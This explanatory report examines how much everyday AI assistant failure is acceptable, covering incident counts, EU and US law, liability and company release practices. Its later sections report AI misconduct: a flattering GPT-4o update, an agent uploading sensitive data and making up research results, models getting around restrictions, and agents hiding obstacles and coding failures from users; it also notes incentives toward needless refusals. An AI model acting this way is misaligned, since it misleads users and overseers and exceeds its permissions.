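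Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But two of the 12 covered large numbers of people or chatbots, so the estimated number of cases rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one and three without duplicates and general news stories. Depending on the method of counting, cases rose threefold, sixfold or more than 5,000-fold. None of these figures is adjusted for the growing number of people who use chatbots.

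### Separating harm from exposure

To deal with that last problem, Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately. They first write a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. They then make both estimates for two periods, using official records if possible, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, they don't make an estimate.

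The trends in exposure and in the resulting failure rate then place the problem in one of four categories:

| Category | Exposure | Failure rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising | Act urgently |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady | Keep monitoring closely |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady | Protect the people still affected |
| Receding | Falling or steady | Falling | Continue the present approach |

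If either trend is too uncertain, the problem is unclassifiable.

Their main example compares 2024 with 2025 by the number of conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged an American user or failed to discourage them. To estimate exposure, they calculated that the number of Americans using chatbots each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicidal thoughts or self-harm each week, which is OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in October 2025.

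They used OpenAI's test results for the ChatGPT models of the time to estimate what share of these conversations went wrong. The estimates were 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | About 1.7 times as many |
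| Failure rate | 60% | 33% | About 0.55 of its former level |

The problem counts as "mitigating" because exposure rose and the failure rate fell, even though the number of bad conversations grew by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues roughly guessed that the harm estimate could be off by up to a factor of 2 and the exposure estimate by up to a factor of 1.5. After allowing for those errors, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%.

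The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high, because the share of conversations that went wrong comes from OpenAI's deliberately hard tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use. The totals are also for responses, not injuries, and are calculated as if other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a trend is more reliable than a total, because a constant bias cancels out when they compare two years. But OpenAI's later figures suggest this bias isn't constant. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, failures on hard prompts about self-harm fell by three-quarters, while failures in real use fell by only a third. If something similar happened between 2024 and 2025, the true failure rate fell less than they estimated.

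Separating harm from exposure is still a good idea, and a company could do it far better with its own records. The example also shows that an assistant could meet a limit on its failure rate while exceeding a limit on the total number of failures.

### Which limits could anyone check now?

A large AI company could already check a limit of about one failure in 10,000 replies, at least in ordinary chat and for failures that a grader can recognise reliably. GPT-5.4's rate of unsafe replies about self-harm, for example, was 3.7 per 100,000. If OpenAI graded one reply from each of its 700,000 conversations, it found about 26 failures. Allowing only for chance, the true rate would then be between about 2.4 and 5.4 per 100,000. Even if the grader missed two in every five failures, the rate would still be below one in 10,000.

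Limits on agents' unwanted actions are harder to check. OpenAI has replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, with another AI model imitating the tools. By the rule of three, even finding no failures would show only that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 40,000 such sessions. It would show little about how agents handle other people's inboxes.

An independent auditor with access to company data could make the checkable limits much more credible. The auditor could choose the random sample, have people recheck some of the grader's decisions, including replies it passed, and publish the number of relevant conversations alongside the number of failures. The people rechecking would have to read some private conversations, but far fewer than the whole sample.

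Even full access to conversations wouldn't reveal how many people were injured. A duty to report serious injuries would reveal some cases, though many would still go unreported. Calculating a rate would also require a measure of exposure, like the mileage Waymo publishes with its crash reports.

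## What do laws and courts now treat as safe enough?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, Britain or the United States sets a maximum failure rate for AI assistants. The EU's AI Act will require some companies to judge whether the remaining risk in their systems is acceptable, but this duty doesn't start until December 2027 and may not cover general assistants. American states have passed laws about catastrophes and companion chatbots, but few about everyday failures of general assistants. Courts deal with much of the rest case by case, after someone has been harmed.

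### The European rule on residual risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and leaves most systems alone. Among legal systems, the strictest rules apply to "high-risk" ones. These include software that screens job applicants, scores people for credit, marks exams or helps run a power grid, as well as AI in products that need an outside safety check before sale, such as many medical devices.

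The maker of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and repeat the process for as long as the system is in use. The European Commission's *Article 9*, in its current text, requires that the remaining, or residual, risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole be "judged to be acceptable". The maker must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable people.

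A probabilistic threshold is a kind of pass mark. For example, a company might decide that its software may wrongly reject no more than one qualified applicant in 200. It has to choose the threshold in advance, so it can't adjust it to fit the results. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to a limit on failures, but Article 9 contains no numbers and doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The company chooses the numbers and decides how much risk to accept, and a regulator may later disagree.

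Technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest.

The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU published the amending law on 24 July. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

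### Could a general assistant be high-risk?

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include answering the public's questions about medicines, homework or a break-up. On an ordinary reading, most general assistants therefore fall outside the risk-management requirements in Article 9.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) proposes a much broader reading. If a company presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it would be taken to intend those uses too, and the system would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the company's advertising promoted them. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" that could bring chatbots and agents under the rules.

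The broader reading could matter a lot for everyday failures. Suppose an assistant counts as high-risk because its maker lets employers use it to sort CVs. Article 9 covers the risks of using a system for its intended purpose, and a general assistant's purpose includes answering questions about medicines. The maker might therefore also have to show that the residual risk from wrong answers about doses is acceptable.

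But the guidelines are a draft, and even a final version wouldn't bind the courts. A company could also avoid the rules by clearly excluding CV screening and the other listed uses wherever it describes the assistant, which wouldn't help the person asking about a dose.

### "As far as possible"

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required companies to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*. A company can always add one more safeguard, so it could never tell when it had done enough.

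They based part of their case on medical devices, for which EU law used the same phrase. The international standard on managing the risks of these devices had let manufacturers consider costs, much as ALARP does, but the Commission objected in 2010. A clarification to the standard then stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that nobody was sure where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep considering costs, but in a separate document, so a rule that looked strict gave companies a reason to hide how they made decisions.

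Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It weighs how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how much a precaution would cost, and how much less useful the precaution would make the activity. They illustrate the last factor with a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour, which would prevent a lot of deaths but make cars nearly useless.

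A reasonableness test can also be stricter than a requirement to reduce risk "as far as possible". A maker who has taken every possible precaution has met that requirement, but still shouldn't release the system if it is too dangerous for the good it does.

The main objection is that a company's engineers would be weighing other people's safety and rights against its profits. Even judges, who have the authority to make such trade-offs, find them difficult. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this objection seriously, and want regulators to give detailed guidance and affected people to have a say.

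Lawmakers accepted some of the changes the two had supported:

| | Commission's proposal (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| How far to reduce them | "As far as possible" | "As far as technically feasible" | "In as far as technically feasible" |
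| Judgement on what is left | "Acceptable" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "Judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing precautions against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The final Act also covers only risks that a company can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information. But it doesn't mention cost, and legal scholars disagree about whether companies may consider it.

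Read literally, "technically feasible" is still a severe standard, because an assistant can feasibly refuse every question about medicines. A sensible reading has to take into account the useful answers people would lose through such refusals. Article 9 gives this reading some support by referring to "an appropriate balance" in how companies carry out their safety measures, but it doesn't include a method for striking that balance.

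### An ALARP reading of the Act

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann fills the gap with ALARP. He compares banned systems to HSE's unacceptable region, high-risk systems to the tolerable region, and the rest to the broadly acceptable region. In his view, the maker of a high-risk system must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be "grossly disproportionate to the benefits".

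This would give companies a point at which they could stop reducing risk, and regulators could draw on decades of British experience. But "grossly disproportionate" is Teichmann's phrase and doesn't appear in Article 9. Adopting it would also bring in the British dispute over what it means.

The comparison between HSE's risk categories and the Act's tiers works least well for everyday assistants. HSE calls a risk broadly acceptable because it is small. The Act puts a system in one of its lower tiers because of what the system is for, whether or not anyone has measured the harm it does. Chatbots that aren't high-risk mainly have to tell users they are talking to a machine, and Teichmann places such systems in the "broadly acceptable or low-risk region". A chatbot could stay in that tier even if it regularly recommended dangerous doses of medication.

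### What counts as a serious incident

The Act also obliges companies to report some failures. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
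- serious harm to property or the environment

Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a high-risk system will have 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it, or 10 days if someone has died.

The threshold for serious harm to health is fairly low. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines it to include any condition that puts someone in hospital and any psychological illness that stops a person from functioning day to day. It also includes indirect harm, such as when software misreads a scan and the doctor then gives the wrong treatment.

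The definition leaves out every failure that doesn't end in serious harm. The Commission points out that companies have no duty to report ordinary "incidents", so if an assistant gave 10,000 wrong doses and pharmacists caught all but one, at most one case would be reportable. A fine for a late tax return probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a false belief that doesn't amount to serious illness.

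The draft guidance also excludes harm that results from users' "unexpected errors". This shouldn't excuse an assistant that gives bad advice because a patient forgot to mention a symptom. Many people in the Oxford trial left out symptoms that mattered, so that error is no longer unexpected.

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including those behind the best-known assistants, must already report serious incidents under a separate duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious mental or physical harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused a death is enough to require a report. In the final report, the company must analyse the root cause and describe any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses.

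This is the closest the EU comes to collecting information about everyday failures. But a company has to report near misses only after it learns that someone has been seriously harmed. Act legal's list of the required information doesn't include how many similar conversations ended well, so a regulator couldn't calculate a failure rate from the reports.

The same companies must also manage "systemic" risks. Under the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), they choose their own criteria for accepting these risks, add a safety margin, and don't go ahead with a model that doesn't meet them. The Code focuses mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so a company could follow it closely without setting a limit on wrong doses.

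### The gap in the middle

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

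The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

These thresholds resemble HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 people, and they miss everyday failures for the same reason. Here is how the European reporting duty for powerful models and California's law would apply to four invented events:

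| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist catches an assistant's wrong dose | No | No |
| A wrong dose puts one user in hospital | Yes, if the company finds out | No |
| Wrong doses kill 60 users in separate homes | Yes, if the company finds out | No |
| A model helps a terrorist kill 60 people with a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes |

Other American laws regulate conversations directly. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. The law excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Whether a general assistant counts may depend on how human-like and personal its conversations are.

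Under SB 243, a company must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. To offer the chatbot, the company must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, the company must remind users it knows are children to take a break. New York has had similar rules for AI companions since November 2025.

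An inspector can easily check whether a company meets duties like these, such as showing a reminder after three hours. It is much harder to find out whether the reminder helps. A company could follow every rule while its chatbot responded badly to most people who hint at distress.

From July 2027, companies will also have to report how many times a year they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because more users were in distress or because the chatbot had become better at detecting distress. It also leaves out everyone the chatbot missed. California could make the report much more useful by also asking companies to check a random sample of conversations for missed cases.

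### Britain's tangible items

Britain's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers make new safety rules for products, but it defines a product as "a tangible item that results from a method of production". Ministers could therefore use the Act to regulate a talking teddy bear but not an assistant on a website, even if both used the same model and gave a child the same dangerous advice.

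British politicians have pressed hardest for proof of safety in toys. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 52 MPs and peers called for shops to stop selling toys with AI chatbots until the toys are proved safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

It is reasonable to demand proof that a toy is safe, since a child can easily do without it, but someone would still have to decide what counts as proof. If 1,000 test conversations produced no dangerous replies, the rule of three would show only that such replies occur in fewer than about one conversation in 330.

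Two parliamentary committees have looked at AI more broadly. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI safety law and an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British regulation. The first is headed "Define the harms and acceptable risks", and others concern safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reports, and compensation. Committees can only recommend changes, so for now people harmed by an assistant at home have to rely mainly on general law and the courts.

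### Negligence and the Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The man who was supposed to look after it had been ashore since the previous afternoon. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He thought the answer depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

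B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours.

The formula can be applied to the invented assistant that answers 520 million questions about doses a year and makes 520 people ill. Suppose that checking its answers against a reliable list would cost £2 million a year and prevent 400 illnesses, and that each illness does £10,000 of harm. The expected loss that the check would prevent is:

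400 × £10,000 = £4 million a year

The check costs half as much as the harm it prevents, so leaving it out is negligent. The result is the same for a single question, where the check costs about 0.4p and prevents about 0.8p of expected harm. A court would go wrong only if it compared the £2 million cost of protecting every user with the harm to one user, instead of the harm to all of them. It might do this because it usually has one injured person in front of it, and £2 million looks like an absurd price for preventing one £10,000 illness.

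Hand's formula is less demanding than ALARP. If the check cost £6 million, leaving it out wouldn't be negligent under the formula, but a British employer required to apply a disproportion factor of 2 would still need to add it.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that probabilities and losses are too hard to estimate precisely, so judges mostly try to avoid an obvious mismatch between the risk and the precautions. With AI assistants, the company usually holds the best evidence about how often a failure happens, and an injured user may have to go to court to see it.

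### When is a design defective?

People injured by a defective product can often sue its maker without having to prove that the maker was careless. American courts mainly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which usually means comparing it with a reasonable alternative.

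In California, a design can be found defective either because the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or because its risks outweigh its benefits. On the second test, the state's supreme court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that once an injured person has shown that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states make the injured person show that a safer design was available.

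The consumer-expectations test is a poor fit for AI assistants. Nearly everyone has heard that these assistants make mistakes, so an unreliable one might be as safe as people expect. A company could lower the legal standard it must meet by warning users more often.

The evidence is more useful under the risk-utility test. Peart and colleagues, for example, found that one model responded to gradually revealed distress far better than most of the others tested. A lawyer could argue that this model proves a safer design was possible. The maker of a worse model would reply that it can't simply copy a competitor's training. That is a fair point for a small firm but less convincing from a large one.

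Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that product liability covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. An AI company could make a similar argument if its assistant gave someone the wrong dose, but the argument would be weaker because the company designs and trains the system that writes the answer, while the publisher only printed someone else's work.

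### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids part of this dispute by explicitly treating software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is for, and any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold.

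"Entitled to expect" is a better test than "expect", because people can be entitled to more safety than experience has led them to expect. As in EU product safety law, a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. The maker of an agent that wiped someone's family photographs could therefore be liable. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't make a maker liable for a tax fine caused by an assistant's mistake. It also distinguishes software from information, such as the contents of an e-book, and courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's bad advice is a defect in the software or just bad information.

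Injured people should find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm also creates a presumption of defect. Once Article 9 applies, a maker that hasn't properly managed the risks of its high-risk system may therefore find it harder to defend itself in court.

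### Two chatbot cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot's false statement cost a customer a few hundred dollars. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel, as it stated on another page of its website.

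Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

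The tribunal didn't need to know how often the chatbot was wrong. Moffatt would have been just as badly misled if the chatbot had given 99,999 correct answers before that one. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a business's statements about its own prices. A general assistant that gets Air Canada's policy wrong differs because it doesn't speak for the airline and usually comes with a warning that it makes mistakes.

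In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She argued, among other things, that the app's design was defective. The defendants asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbots' words were protected speech.

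In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for those about the ideas it expressed. She also wasn't prepared, at that stage, to rule that the chatbots' output was speech.

That ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, so the judge had to assume Garcia's account was true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. No jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court considered whether the app was a product. The case shows that a design claim against a chatbot can survive an early challenge, but it gives other companies little guidance on how safe a design has to be.

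### Liability or limits set in advance?

Liability doesn't require anyone to choose an acceptable failure rate. If companies pay for all the harm they cause, they have a reason to adopt every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones no regulator has thought of. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that this works best when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, as AI companies do.

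Shavell also argued that liability works badly when injured people are unlikely to sue, or when the company couldn't afford to pay. Large AI companies can afford most individual claims, but many users won't sue. In the dose example, the company would have to pay for the harm in at least half of the 400 preventable cases before the £2 million check saved it money. If only one victim in 20 received compensation, it would pay:

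400 × 1/20 × £10,000 = £200,000 a year

Paying the claims would then be ten times cheaper than preventing the illnesses. The problem is worse for small losses. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$650, and hardly anyone would over a $30 late fee, even if the mistake had cost a million people $30 each. Lawmakers can partly correct this by setting a minimum payment. SB 243, for example, lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation.

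Some harm is impossible to prove in court. Take Hansson's example of a substance that raises the number of deaths in a group from 100 to 105, and suppose that an assistant had the same effect. Without other evidence, the chance that it caused any particular death would be:

5 ÷ 105 ≈ 4.8%

Civil courts generally require a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm, so all 105 families would lose and the company would pay nothing for the five deaths. If there had been four deaths without the assistant and nine with it, the probability would be about 56%. All nine families might then win, and the company would pay for four deaths it hadn't caused. A saved conversation sometimes provides better evidence than these averages because it records exactly what the assistant told the person, but it can't show what the person would have done otherwise.

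A limit on the failure rate would avoid these problems, because nobody would have to prove who was injured or persuade them to sue. But somebody would have to set the limit and check it, and fatal mistakes are too rare to measure reliably. They are also the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, since a bereaved family has a much stronger reason to sue than someone charged a late fee. Limits are therefore best for frequent, minor failures, with rare, serious ones left to liability.

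Liability also gives companies another reason to make their assistants refuse too often. Someone who guesses a dose because the assistant wouldn't help almost certainly has no claim, since companies generally have no legal duty to answer. A regulator that sets limits can count unnecessary refusals as failures too.

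## How do AI companies decide which failures to live with?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which everyday failures should delay a release or force a withdrawal, because there are few legal limits on such failures. They have published detailed rules for catastrophic risks. For wrong answers, flattery and unwanted actions, they publish test results but rarely, if ever, say which result would stop a release. The best evidence of which failures they will accept is therefore how they have responded to past ones.

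### Thresholds for severe harm

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable. The promise let them base these thresholds on estimates of risk, a model's capabilities or other factors (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Most companies chose capabilities, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

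OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is typical. It covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards. The threshold describes what the model can do, not how likely someone is to use it for an attack or how many people an attack would hurt.

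Anthropic also requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a precaution, before determining whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. It expected these protections to make Claude refuse questions only on a very narrow set of topics, so they did not govern how Claude answers a question about chest pain. Google DeepMind's framework covers much the same dangers as the other two.

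Capabilities are a reasonable place to start when there is no record of the disaster in question. Raman and colleagues point out that estimates of how likely such events are can vary too widely to set a clear line. But Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability shows only that a harm is possible. They also found that companies often leave out a safety margin and don't explain how they decide whether a model's combined risks are acceptable.

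Companies can't simply extend this approach to everyday failures. A model crosses a capability threshold by getting better at something, but it gives a wrong dose because it isn't reliably good at something, so a more capable model may well give fewer wrong doses. Companies also have records of everyday failures, so they have less need of a substitute for the failure rate.

Raman and colleagues argue that the focus on advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities comes at the expense of present hazards. In April 2025 OpenAI narrowed its focus further by dropping persuasion from the risks it tracks, because it didn't meet the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, following a breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin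 (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%, which is large enough to suggest that OpenAI takes these thresholds seriously.

It makes sense to keep separate rules for catastrophes, but everyday failures have no equivalent. OpenAI does test for these everyday failures and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on health and hallucinations, separate from the one on the Preparedness Framework.

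### The update that flattered its users

Ten days after OpenAI published the 2025 version of its framework, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

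OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened. During training, the company scores a model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users, and adjusts the model to favour higher-scoring answers. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main score's influence, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

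Before its release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the good results against these testers' unease. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

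The users' approval was weak evidence because people tend to enjoy flattery, as the thumbs-up ratings of Claude's conversations also suggest. A trial that measures only whether people like a model can't detect faults they enjoy, such as flattery.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and spent two days watching how people used the new version. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It didn't use a numerical threshold to decide on the withdrawal, and its account includes no estimate of how many people received harmful replies.

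Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its progress. After the withdrawal, it added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It also promised to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when the metrics look good.

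That was an improvement, especially for failures that nobody knows how to measure yet. But OpenAI didn't say how much deception or unreliability would be too much, so the decision still depends on the judgement of whoever is in charge of the release.

### Published rates without a published limit

OpenAI has since come closer to stating a limit. Before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it used its replay method to estimate how often the new model's replies would break the company's rules. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of replies would comply with OpenAI's harassment policy. About one in 2,100 would break it, before accounting for the company's other safeguards.

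OpenAI said it used these estimates mainly to check whether the new model was worse than the old one. If it had seen "more substantial deterioration" in the most important categories, it would have investigated further and judged the model more cautiously. This is a kind of trigger, but it has no numerical threshold and leads to an investigation instead of a delay.

The same card reports that GPT-5.4 asked users for missing information in health conversations much less often than GPT-5.2 did, and OpenAI listed this as one of the model's main weaknesses. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, the score fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.6%. On a version limited to criteria that doctors agree on, it rose from 94.5% to 96.6%. In the Oxford trial, people often left out symptoms that mattered, so asking fewer questions could do more harm in practice than the small drop in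 the overall score suggests. OpenAI may still have been right to release the model, since its answers were better when it had enough information. But readers can't tell from the card how large a drop in questions would have led OpenAI to delay the release.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 Instant after finding that it did worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules. The company attributed some of the errors to faulty grading and said it would investigate the rest "for future updates".

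GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with this model, the model did something in about 0.25% of them that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples included uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service and making up research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI acknowledged misbehaviour was more common than in earlier models but said that "the absolute number remains low". OpenAI advised people to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks.

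One task in 400 may sound rare. But someone who gives an agent ten similar tasks every working day would experience about six such actions a year:

10 tasks × 250 days × 0.0025 ≈ 6

Whether that is low depends on the actions, since six unrequested changes to a file would be a nuisance but six uploads of confidential data could end someone's career. The advice to supervise helps programmers who know what to look for, but Transformer points out that less experienced users probably won't notice a problem until it has caused harm.

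Anthropic measures unwanted actions too. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual outputs. It is tempting to conclude that this model was at least 25 times safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two companies counted different things:

| Model | What the company counted | Published rate | The company's advice |
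|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding tasks with an action the user would strongly object to | About 0.25% of tasks | Supervise the model's work |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Outputs in which the model got around a restriction | Under 0.01% of outputs | Don't run the model unmonitored |

If an agent produced 100 outputs per task, and each had a 0.01% chance of getting around a restriction, this would happen in about 1% of tasks, four times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true figure could be far lower, since Anthropic gave only an upper bound and the two companies counted different kinds of failure. Without a shared way of counting, nobody can tell which company tolerates more failures.

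### Agents that leave out the bad news

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model follows what people intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions.

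An omission like this can turn a harmless failure into a harmful one. If an agent can't find last month's sales figures and tells the user, the user sends the file and loses five minutes. If it writes the report without them and doesn't mention the gap, the user may give a client the wrong numbers. In the formula for harm, the omission increases the share of failures that lead to harm, because it removes the user's best chance to catch them.

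*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a report by the news site The New Stack that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Even if that is right, the ratio doesn't show how often Astra hides failures.

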